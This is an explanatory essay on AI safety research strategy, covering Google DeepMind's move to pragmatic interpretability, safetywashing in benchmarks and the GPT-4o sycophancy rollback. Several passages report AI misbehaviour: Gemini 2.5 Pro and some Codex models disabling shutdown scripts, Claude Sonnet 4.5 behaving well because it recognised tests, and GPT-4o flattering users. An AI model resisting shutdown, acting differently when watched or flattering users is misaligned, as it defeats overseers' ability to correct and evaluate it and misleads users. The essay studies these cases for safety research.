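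With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. This can happen when an added option does best on the practice examples by luck. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful improvement in harder conditions that should have given them a better chance, such as having as few as two training examples or very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. They didn't beat a linear probe when up to half the training labels were wrong, either. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance in language, autoencoder probes often did worse.

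Both tests suited linear probes in that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders seem more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, with brackets at the end for example, so a probe could have separated them by formatting instead of harmfulness. The researchers thought they could probably have found this problem another way. The results are good evidence against using an autoencoder to detect a known concept, but much weaker evidence against using one to explore.

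Smith and colleagues said their own results wouldn't have been enough to make the team change direction. But other groups had also gotten disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, so the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

The team also came to doubt reconstruction accuracy as a measure of progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make reconstructions more accurate. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a slightly better one would let people do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

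### A different purpose

Bad results led the team to ask what its main tool had been for, and the answer then affected its other projects. The team had set the tool aside before it published a new statement of the team's purpose, so it didn't simply adopt a purpose and then follow it.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team was giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead look for problems that somebody has to solve before AGI arrives and that people with its skills were unusually well placed to work on. It didn't want everyone else to stop and called complete reverse engineering one bet among several, but it thought most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

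The team was disappointed with progress towards complete understanding, and some of the obstacles looked hard to overcome. For example, when researchers disable part of a network to learn what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes the result misleading. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study. For instance, before 2025, researchers had seen hardly any models change their behaviour because they recognised a test. The team also took seriously the chance that AGI would arrive within two to five years, and it particularly valued work that would be useful by then.

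A companion post from Google DeepMind describes the problems the team now favours, such as working out why a model put a security hole into important monitoring code. People would need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. Explaining one incident like this is far more manageable than proving that a model is safe, because researchers only need enough evidence to choose between a few hypotheses, while a proof of safety would have to cover everything the model might ever do.

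The team also wants better monitors that can check a model while it runs, using little compute. It had treated linear probes as an uninteresting baseline in its experiments, but now it wants to improve them.

In one early project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While working through mathematics problems, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to let the shutdown happen. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the two conflicting tasks had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

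The team didn't need to look inside the network, which is close to what Segerie had predicted. But the explanation doesn't cover every model. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The team denied that it had changed direction to look useful to Google, saying it had a lot of freedom and that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Its choice matters a good deal because the area is so small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on interpretability in this way.

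### From a goal to something measurable

The team starts with a theory of impact and picks a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a "North Star", that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. This goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet, so the team looks for a proxy task that it can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal.

The team's favourite example is safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it misbehaves, but the check is useless if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The intermediate goal is to make models believe they aren't being tested, so that they act as they would in normal use.

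Anthropic had met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore recorded its activations on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, and took the difference:

*v = a(test) − a(real user)*.

They then subtracted this difference, or steering vector, from the activations during the tests:

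*x′ = x − cv*,

where *c* sets how strongly to push. The model now misbehaved about 8% of the time. No sparse autoencoder had done better than this one pair of prompts, despite all the effort researchers had put into finding cleaner directions.

The researchers needed to choose vectors by measuring whether the model still recognised the tests, rather than by how much it misbehaved. If they had picked the vector that caused the most misbehaviour, they might simply have made the model worse, and the misbehaviour rate would no longer have been informative. Recognition was also hard to measure, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing its behaviour.

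Finally, the team checks that the proxy still tracks the goal. The vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused misbehaviour that Sonnet 4.5 would not otherwise have shown. The team doubted this but thought it important to rule out. One way would be to subtract the same vector when the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model misbehaves more there as well, subtracting the vector is probably doing more than hiding the test.

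The table gives some of the team's other pairs of goals and proxies, and how each proxy could mislead.

| Stepping-stone goal | Proxy task | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | They might succeed by searching for suspicious training documents, which may not work in a real case |
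| Detect deception in future systems | Catch current models lying in natural situations, such as about having faked a test | An apparent lie may be a mistake |
| Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from its data | Put the cue in every example and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data | The method may work only for that kind of cue |

When choosing a proxy task, it helps for the team to ask whether success at it would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that only detects lies when a model writes "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss every lie from a model that doesn't write down its intention.

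People disagree about which proxies most resemble the future. The team prefers problems that arise naturally in current models, because artificial ones may have their own quirks. One reader replied that future models will know much more about how people test them, so researchers should deliberately give today's models that knowledge. For instance, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first few words of a model's answer for it, but a more capable model might learn to anticipate this. The team accepted that artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but didn't consider them useful for open-ended exploration.

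### Projects that start from curiosity

The method described so far applies to what the team calls focused projects, which start with a goal and a proxy. Researchers may still have to try many ideas. In the project in the last row of the table, two researchers went through several failed methods and datasets before they succeeded by removing the activations linked to the unwanted concept during training.

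Exploratory projects begin with an interesting question, and the proxy comes later. The team suggests starting in a setting that could be useful for several reasons, such as long written reasoning or strange behaviour in a released model. Researchers can then follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they look for an objective test of their findings. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, though they may extend the period once.

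For example, two researchers whom the team supervised compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length. Most of the differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the trained model went back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. They tested this by having the original model write the answers while the trained one controlled when it went back. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training. They hadn't planned the test beforehand, but it could have proved them wrong.

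Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly a good idea shows promise. In a year, a researcher could try 26 ideas for two weeks each or four ideas for three months each. If three months is always enough to recognise a good idea, and we ignore the time needed for follow-up, the short trials will find more good ideas as long as more than 4 in 26 good ideas (about 15%) look promising within two weeks. That threshold seems low, but ideas that take longer to show promise may be worth much more, in which case the number of good ideas found is the wrong comparison. The team allows longer periods for work with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of network.

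The Google DeepMind team's favourite success, the work on Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, doesn't fit its rules perfectly. The work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on another project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything they could test. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful before then. The Google DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so there is nearly always something to find. That is plausible, but it means the example is better support for testing ideas on real models than for choosing a proxy first.

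### The case for complete understanding

A few days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal the team had given up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compared partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. A proper debugger lets the programmer see what is happening, and often shows at once that several assumptions were false. A comparable tool for AI models could matter a great deal for a scheming model, which may behave exactly like an honest one until it has a reason not to.

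Gao's other main argument, about future systems, is that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. This is a weakness of the steering vector, because researchers who suppress test awareness without fully understanding it have little warning of when a new model will need a different method. One reader added that developers who rely on signals from inside a model may end up favouring models that hide those signals, and hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to fool.

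Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can test a claim that a small circuit explains some behaviour by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations and checking whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures so far, so there is plenty of room to improve.

There has been progress on the weaker measures. The circuit described in 2022 for choosing between names like "Mary" and "John" included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out other large parts of the model. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they built new models that are easier to interpret, so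 the two results aren't directly comparable, and their method can't scale up to the most capable models. Gao hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would teach people how to understand a larger one.

A sceptical reader doubted that complete understanding was possible even in principle. A capable model contains an enormous amount of detail about the world, and researchers would have to understand all of it to be sure that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns an explanation. If they settle for explanations that are only more reliable than other people's, their goal starts to look like the pragmatic one. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

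The Google DeepMind team and Gao agree that the field should do both kinds of work, but they disagree about which kind the next researcher should do and how to judge the results. The team wants to judge ambitious projects by their results on practical tasks, while Gao wants stricter tests of understanding. The team's approach seems better if the first dangerous systems come soon and resemble today's language models, because it could help in time and current models would be good proxies. Gao's approach looks stronger if those systems are further away or very different.

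Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected more broadly to the team's reasoning because he doubts that people can plan breakthroughs. He also feared that pragmatic projects would drift into producing evidence for politicians and company leaders instead of making models more aligned. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows why this is a fair concern, since finding the 8% didn't make the model safer and helps only if someone at the company acts on it.

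### When the score replaces the understanding

A 2026 critique of the team's approach argues against trying to understand a model and improve a score at the same time. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but the results have to compete with simpler methods that don't need it. Projects that teach people something end unless they also improve the score, and researchers may then stop noticing the difference between the two. The critic would rather they committed to one goal or the other.

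The critic's example is a recent method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in plain language. The method can't show which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the description may include content that the activations don't contain. A monitor built this way might wrongly report that a model suspects it is being tested. The critic thinks the method could fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

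The team can partly answer the critic, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who find a model's secret goal, or correctly predict which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving people, have learned something about the model. The Google DeepMind team also expects new methods to beat simpler ones, but judges explanatory projects mainly by whether their predictions turn out to be right. The critic's worry applies most to a team that ignores this distinction and drops a correct explanation because a cruder method got the same score.

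The same idea could help with the word-based descriptions. If a description indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can change whatever seems to have caused the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can also try the method on models in which they have planted secret goals. These checks can show how often people should trust a description, though they can't prove that every description is accurate.

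So far, neither approach has a decisive result in its favour. Pragmatic researchers have useful techniques whose limits they don't fully understand, and ambitious researchers are still very far from their goal. AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, whereas GPT-1 has over 100 million.

New models will provide a fairer test. If subtracting the difference between two prompts keeps working on each generation, complete understanding will seem less urgent, but Gao's case will be much stronger if the method stops working and only people who understood the mechanism predicted the failure.

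## How research goes wrong when its purpose is unclear

For part of 2024, the Google DeepMind team made its autoencoders more accurate but couldn't say what the extra accuracy would let anyone do. Careful, original research with a harmless goal and an up-to-date strategy can still fail to make AI safer. Researchers may choose a problem because it is easy, care more about a score than what it is meant to measure, produce results that nobody uses, or think up a purpose for work they had already decided to do.

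### Choosing problems because they are easy

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) accuses most AI safety researchers of working on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after the story of a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

His main explanation is selection. Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows, realises correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that Bob is producing something, though hardly anyone can measure how much his work improves humanity's chances.

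Selection can change a field a great deal even if no individual behaves unreasonably. Suppose 50 newcomers start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 80% of the first group and 10% of the second have something to show, and the others leave. After one year, 40 people are working on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. After *n* years, the ratio is

*(0.8 / 0.1)ⁿ = 8ⁿ*

to one, so after two years it is 64 to one. This would happen whether or not the hard problems were more important. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

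He thinks selection also affects which ideas AI companies adopt. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is far too hard to combine with racing, while the other's views could just about justify racing. The chief executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the staff end up with a version that supports racing even more.

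Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch away from hard problems. Carol, working on the same problem as Alice, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody could rely on the feedback to find out what had gone wrong. She wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't depend on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier.

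He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to approach these problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community. He blames the current situation largely on recruitment through student effective altruism clubs.

Wentworth mostly assumes that streetlighting is common and refers readers elsewhere for the detailed arguments. Readers disagreed about how common it is. One had met 100 to 200 people in the field over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. Both may have described their own circles accurately. A later reviewer said that Wentworth had got some checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment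 researchers.

That reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a year's work on it makes a hundredth of the progress, most people should work on the less important one. So it may be reasonable for Carol to return to the easier problem, especially if she can explain how solving it would help.

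Another reply was that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress at first. Scaling up neural networks worked better than approaches that aimed directly at understanding language, even though some language researchers had insisted for years that networks only matched surface patterns and so brought nobody closer to real understanding. Most AI papers during that time contributed nothing to this progress, so a field can advance quickly while producing a lot of bad work.

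Wentworth answered that he worried less about how much bad work there was than about bad work being the most popular. The critic replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well, since many academics had ignored or disliked the early papers on scaling. This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole field, but it doesn't show that any particular easy project will lead to progress.

Debate, which Wentworth gave as Bob's easy problem, has led to hard problems, including exploration hacking and obfuscated arguments. UK AISI's safety case treats both as major obstacles, and they are too hard for work on them to be called streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are tractable. Wentworth would probably still say they aren't the core problems, since he told one reader that the work he had seen on overseeing more capable AI was basically useless for aligning systems much smarter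 than people.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which problems are central. Even people who agree that much safety research misses the point disagree about which research does. Wentworth asks whether a piece of work will still be relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem, which will probably involve changes nobody can predict yet. By this standard, he thinks interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Segerie, by contrast, rejected most of the reasons for doing interpretability.

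The selection explanation is the more convincing of Wentworth's two, because it requires only that people leave or lose funding when they have nothing to show. The flinching explanation is harder to test. Wentworth expects people who flinch to find some justification, and to find another if someone refutes it. But a researcher with a good reason would also give a justification, so we can't tell who has flinched by asking for one.

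It is a warning sign when a project leaves out the part that everything else depends on and nobody else is working on that part. To check for this, the researchers can suppose that the project succeeds completely and ask whether the weakest part of the overall plan would improve. They should also write down which difficulty they have set aside and who will deal with it. A team that designs debates, for example, can assume that the judges are reliable if another team is testing judges.

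### When a score replaces the goal

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. But they may try to raise the score without checking that it still measures what they wanted to improve. For example, TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. A model that knows more will get more of them right, so the model's developers can report that it is more truthful even if they did nothing to make it more honest.

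In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general AI improvements as safety improvements. To investigate how easily this could happen, they compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and combined them into one score for each model:

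*cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂*.

Here *zᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s score on test *j*, and the weights *w* maximize the share of the variation between models that the combined score captures, which was about 71%.

They then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. If there are *n* models with no ties, and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, the rank correlation is

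*ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))*.

This is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four models and one pair of neighbours swapped, it is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing AI on questions about long texts | 0.89 |
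| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

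The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 with capability looks much like another capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. On the benchmarks for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

Sometimes a small change to the measure makes a big difference. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always says 60%, while another is right on 90% and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score takes the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two models get

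*0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24* and *0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09*.

A model with a better Brier score can seem better calibrated when it is only more accurate. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

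### Objections and later evidence

The correlations depend on which models the researchers test. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A correlation could therefore partly reflect how developers happened to build the models. It could also change if, for instance, developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. A member of the team agreed that the correlations might not hold for later models and called them a practical starting point.

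Sycophancy shows why this caution is sensible. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 1.94 against 1.71 (higher is worse). In the next generation, the larger models did slightly better than the smaller ones, at 1.46 against 1.53. The summary suggested that sycophancy might come to decrease as capability increases, but a small difference within one family of models doesn't establish a general trend.

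Another reader noticed that a benchmark can correlate highly with capability yet be of little use for safetywashing. If the weakest model scores 51 and the strongest 53, the benchmark may rank the models in exactly the same order as their capability, but no company could advertise a two-point difference as a great advance. Anyone using this method should therefore look at how much the scores vary as well as at the rankings.

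I is harder to say what researchers should do about a high correlation.

Ren and colleagues would leave the problems that bigger models will solve to capabilities researchers and have safety researchers work on the rest. That makes sense only if general progress will solve those problems well enough and soon enough. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 8% of cases and each generation halves the rate. It takes three generations to reach 1%, but seven to get below 0.1%. If the first really dangerous system arrives in four generations and its rate has to be below 0.1%, somebody has to work on the problem directly.

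A high correlation may also reveal more about the benchmark than about the field. Ren and colleagues count QuALITY as a benchmark for overseeing AI, but raw accuracy on it mostly measures reading ability. People who study debate want to know whether a judge does better with a debate than without one, which they can test without changing the models.

Ren and colleagues call it counterproductive to choose research problems by working back from large risks through abstract arguments. They show that plausible arguments exist on both sides in most areas, and that benchmarks in the same area can have very different correlations with general capabilities, which is a good reason to measure those correlations. However, they didn't test how often people who reason this way predict the correlations correctly. The finding that TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge also doesn't refute an argument that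 deceptive AI would be dangerous. Researchers can work back from a risk to decide what to measure, then use correlations to check whether they are measuring it.

Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format was a better predictor of two benchmarks' similarity than a shared subject.

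One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias score that companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind in 2024 for using part of BBQ in this way.

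A score can also reward a model that makes no judgement at all. The benchmark R-Judge asks models whether recorded actions by AI agents are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, so its score is

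*2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69*.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this beats five of the 21 real models they tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

The opposite mistake is to call an AI agent safe when it was unable to do the harmful task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tries to distinguish safety from inability in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, one of its measures correlated at 0.91 with general capability and another at only 0.24, so a developer could reach very different conclusions about the same agents depending on which measure it used.

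Even a score that measures safety may leave out how bad the failures are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. On such a benchmark, a model that is rude in 1% of conversations would get the same score as one that helps with a weapon in 1% of them.

General progress doesn't improve every score, though. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Research on properties like harm avoidance is less likely to duplicate improvements that developers will get anyway.

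The warning sign is a safety score that rises with each larger model even when nobody has done new safety work. Researchers can test a safety method by applying it to a fixed model and checking whether the score improves more than general ability does. They should also check how well trivial strategies score, such as always answering "unsafe". Any correlation across models should include a reasonable number of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02.

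### Research that never reaches a decision

Researchers can measure the right thing and still have no effect if the people making the decision don't use the results. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days.

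OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as models that mirror users and users who come to rely on models emotionally. But it hadn't made this research part of its launch process, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Outside OpenAI, Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy test in their study the year before.

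sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded that the company hadn't run the right tests. He also asked what such tests would have shown. OpenAI doesn't report what its researchers had found, so their work might not have caught the problem even if the launch team had used it. The case is better evidence that the research had no route to the decision than that it would have changed it.

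Even a test might not have been enough. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* says OpenAI ignored the experts who had raised the alarm. That is harsher than OpenAI's account, in which the company considered their concerns and made the wrong decision.

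Users' approval was especially poor evidence here because the fault was a tendency to please them, so a more flattering model could win more approval while being worse for its users. OpenAI's research therefore needed a place in the launch process, and someone needed the authority to delay a launch over a bad result. The company later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

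The tests also have to cover the right situations. In 2026, Anthropic published figures, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, on how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked it for personal guidance. The rate was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A launch team that saw only the overall rate might miss the conversations where the problem was worst.

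A project is at risk of this failure if the researchers can't name the decision they hope to influence, who will make it and when. One quick test is to write two imaginary reports before starting, one with a reassuring result and one with an alarming one, and show them to the person who is supposed to use the research. If that person would do the same thing after reading either report, the researchers should change the project or find someone else who would use it. If the person says an alarming result would delay a launch, the researchers can ask how strong the evidence would have to be and design the study to provide it.

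### Reasons written after the choice

Researchers may choose a project because they enjoy it or it suits their skills, and only then look for a theory of impact. The theory may be true, but it came too late to stop them from choosing badly.

Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons why people label ordinary AI research as safety research. Others tend to assume that work by a safety team must be relevant to safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from people who fund safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often each one applies.

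Wentworth describes similar reasoning in Carol's case. After turning away from the hard problem, she might say that nobody could solve it without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. He says that when he explains why a project falls short, people usually accept the point but say the work may be part of a larger solution. He thinks this is a demanding claim, because they don't know what the rest of the solution will look like.

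It is worrying if the reasons for a project keep changing while the project stays the same. A real change of purpose should usually affect something, such as which model the team studies, what it measures or when it would stop. Replacing a reason that turned out to be wrong isn't suspicious in itself, since people can have more than one good reason for a project.

Vague reasons are also a warning sign. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives a theory of change for each area of research it covers. For *Other interpretability*, this is to explore alternative conceptual frameworks and methods inspired by physics, 'Or be "pragmatic".' It is hard to think of an interpretability project that this theory would rule out. The listed work includes research on removing a standard component from language models and on extracting memorised books from them, as well as an essay by Dario Amodei,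 Anthropic's chief executive, on why interpretability is urgent.

That is partly because the category is for work that doesn't fit anywhere else, so the entry isn't evidence that any of these researchers chose first and found reasons later. But someone who wanted to join the area couldn't use it to choose a project. A narrower theory for one project might be:

> If we can read a model's beliefs from its activations, a developer can check whether the model is telling users what it believes. We will plant known beliefs in a model and stop if we can't recover them.

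This rules out most of the work in the entry, including some that may be excellent for other reasons. The word "pragmatic" can also be informative if a team defines it, as Google DeepMind's did.

A little probability shows why a reason that fits everything is weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks that 20% of proposals would be useful, and that every useful proposal comes with a plausible theory of impact. If 95% of the useless ones do too, then seeing such a theory raises the chance that a proposal is useful only to

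*0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 21%*.

Now suppose the funder asks for a specific theory that 90% of useful proposals can provide but only 20% of useless ones can. The chance rises to

*0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%*.

The team can test its theory by naming an attractive project that the theory rules out. It should be one the team might have chosen, because almost any theory rules out absurd projects. The team can also give a colleague the theory and short descriptions of ten projects, and ask which ones the theory supports. If the colleague picks nine, the theory probably had little to do with the team's choice of project.

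Work that fails these tests can still be useful, since people sometimes find a good use for a result they produced for another reason. But they should then treat that use as a new claim and check it as they would before starting a project.

### Signs, causes and tests

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The project leaves out the part everything else depends on, and nobody else is working on it | People and funders favour work with quick results | Suppose the project succeeds completely, and ask whether the weakest link has improved |
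| The safety score rises with every larger model | The score mostly measures general ability | Keep the model fixed, apply the safety method, and compare the result with a trivial strategy |
| The team can't name the decision it wants to influence | Nobody has arranged how the result will be used | Show the decision-maker a good and a bad imaginary result, and ask what they would do after each |
| The stated purpose would suit almost any project, or keeps changing while the work stays the same | The team chose the project first | Name an attractive project that the purpose rules out |

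## Keeping a strategy shared and current

An organisation can choose its work for good reasons and continue it for years after those reasons stop being true. Staff who join later may never hear the reasons. Writing the strategy down helps with both problems if people can use it to make decisions and can tell when it is out of date.

### What to write down

Take the organisation that expected, in 2021, the decisive years for AI to begin around 2055 and so decided to train young officials. If it wrote only "We train tomorrow's AI policymakers", its staff wouldn't know whether to offer a place to a fifty-year-old minister, or what to do if AI progressed faster than they expected. It could put something more useful on a single page:

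| Part | What the organisation might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | By 2055, a hundred senior officials in five countries can judge advice about advanced AI for themselves |
| Assumptions | The decisive years begin after 2045, most people we train at 25 stay in government, and governments can still affect the outcome by then |
| Priorities | Recruit graduates, stay in touch with them throughout their careers, and teach skills that won't date |
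| What we won't do | Train serving ministers, campaign for particular laws, or take money from AI companies |
| What would change our mind | If our chosen forecast for the decisive years is earlier than 2040 two years running, or if half of our first class leaves government within five years, the board will reconsider the strategy within three months |

Listing the assumptions shows which parts of the plan depend on them. For example, if the decisive years looked likely to begin in 2035, the goal would still make sense with an earlier date, but recruiting graduates would not.

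A list of things the organisation won't do settles questions that the goal leaves open. For example, a donor might offer to pay for a ministers' summit, which would loosely serve the goal but take up most of a year. The list should therefore include things that someone on the staff would like to do.

For the observations that would change its mind, the organisation has to choose something it can measure, and say who will respond and by when. It doesn't need to decide the new strategy in advance. Waiting for two early forecasts in a row also makes false alarms rarer. Suppose the forecast dips below the line by chance in 20% of years, independently each year. If one dip is enough to reopen the strategy, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is

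*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%*.

If it takes two dips in a row, the chance is about 27%. But waiting for the second dip causes a year's delay when the change is real, which may be too long if AI is progressing quickly.

An organisation may also have reasons not to write down too much. During a 2025 fundraiser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a commenter speaking for MIRI said it wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. It also didn't want to limit itself to projects whose path to impact was short and easy to explain. That seems reasonable for individual projects. But an organisation that makes many unlikely bets should expect most of them to fail, so it can't learn much from those failures about whether its strategy is wrong. This makes it more important to write down the assumptions that the bets share.

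### Coefficient Giving

In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Muehlhauser worked, had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI governance because its views on what would help were still changing too much. It therefore funded research, field-building and advice to governments, and backed only the few intermediate goals it already believed in.

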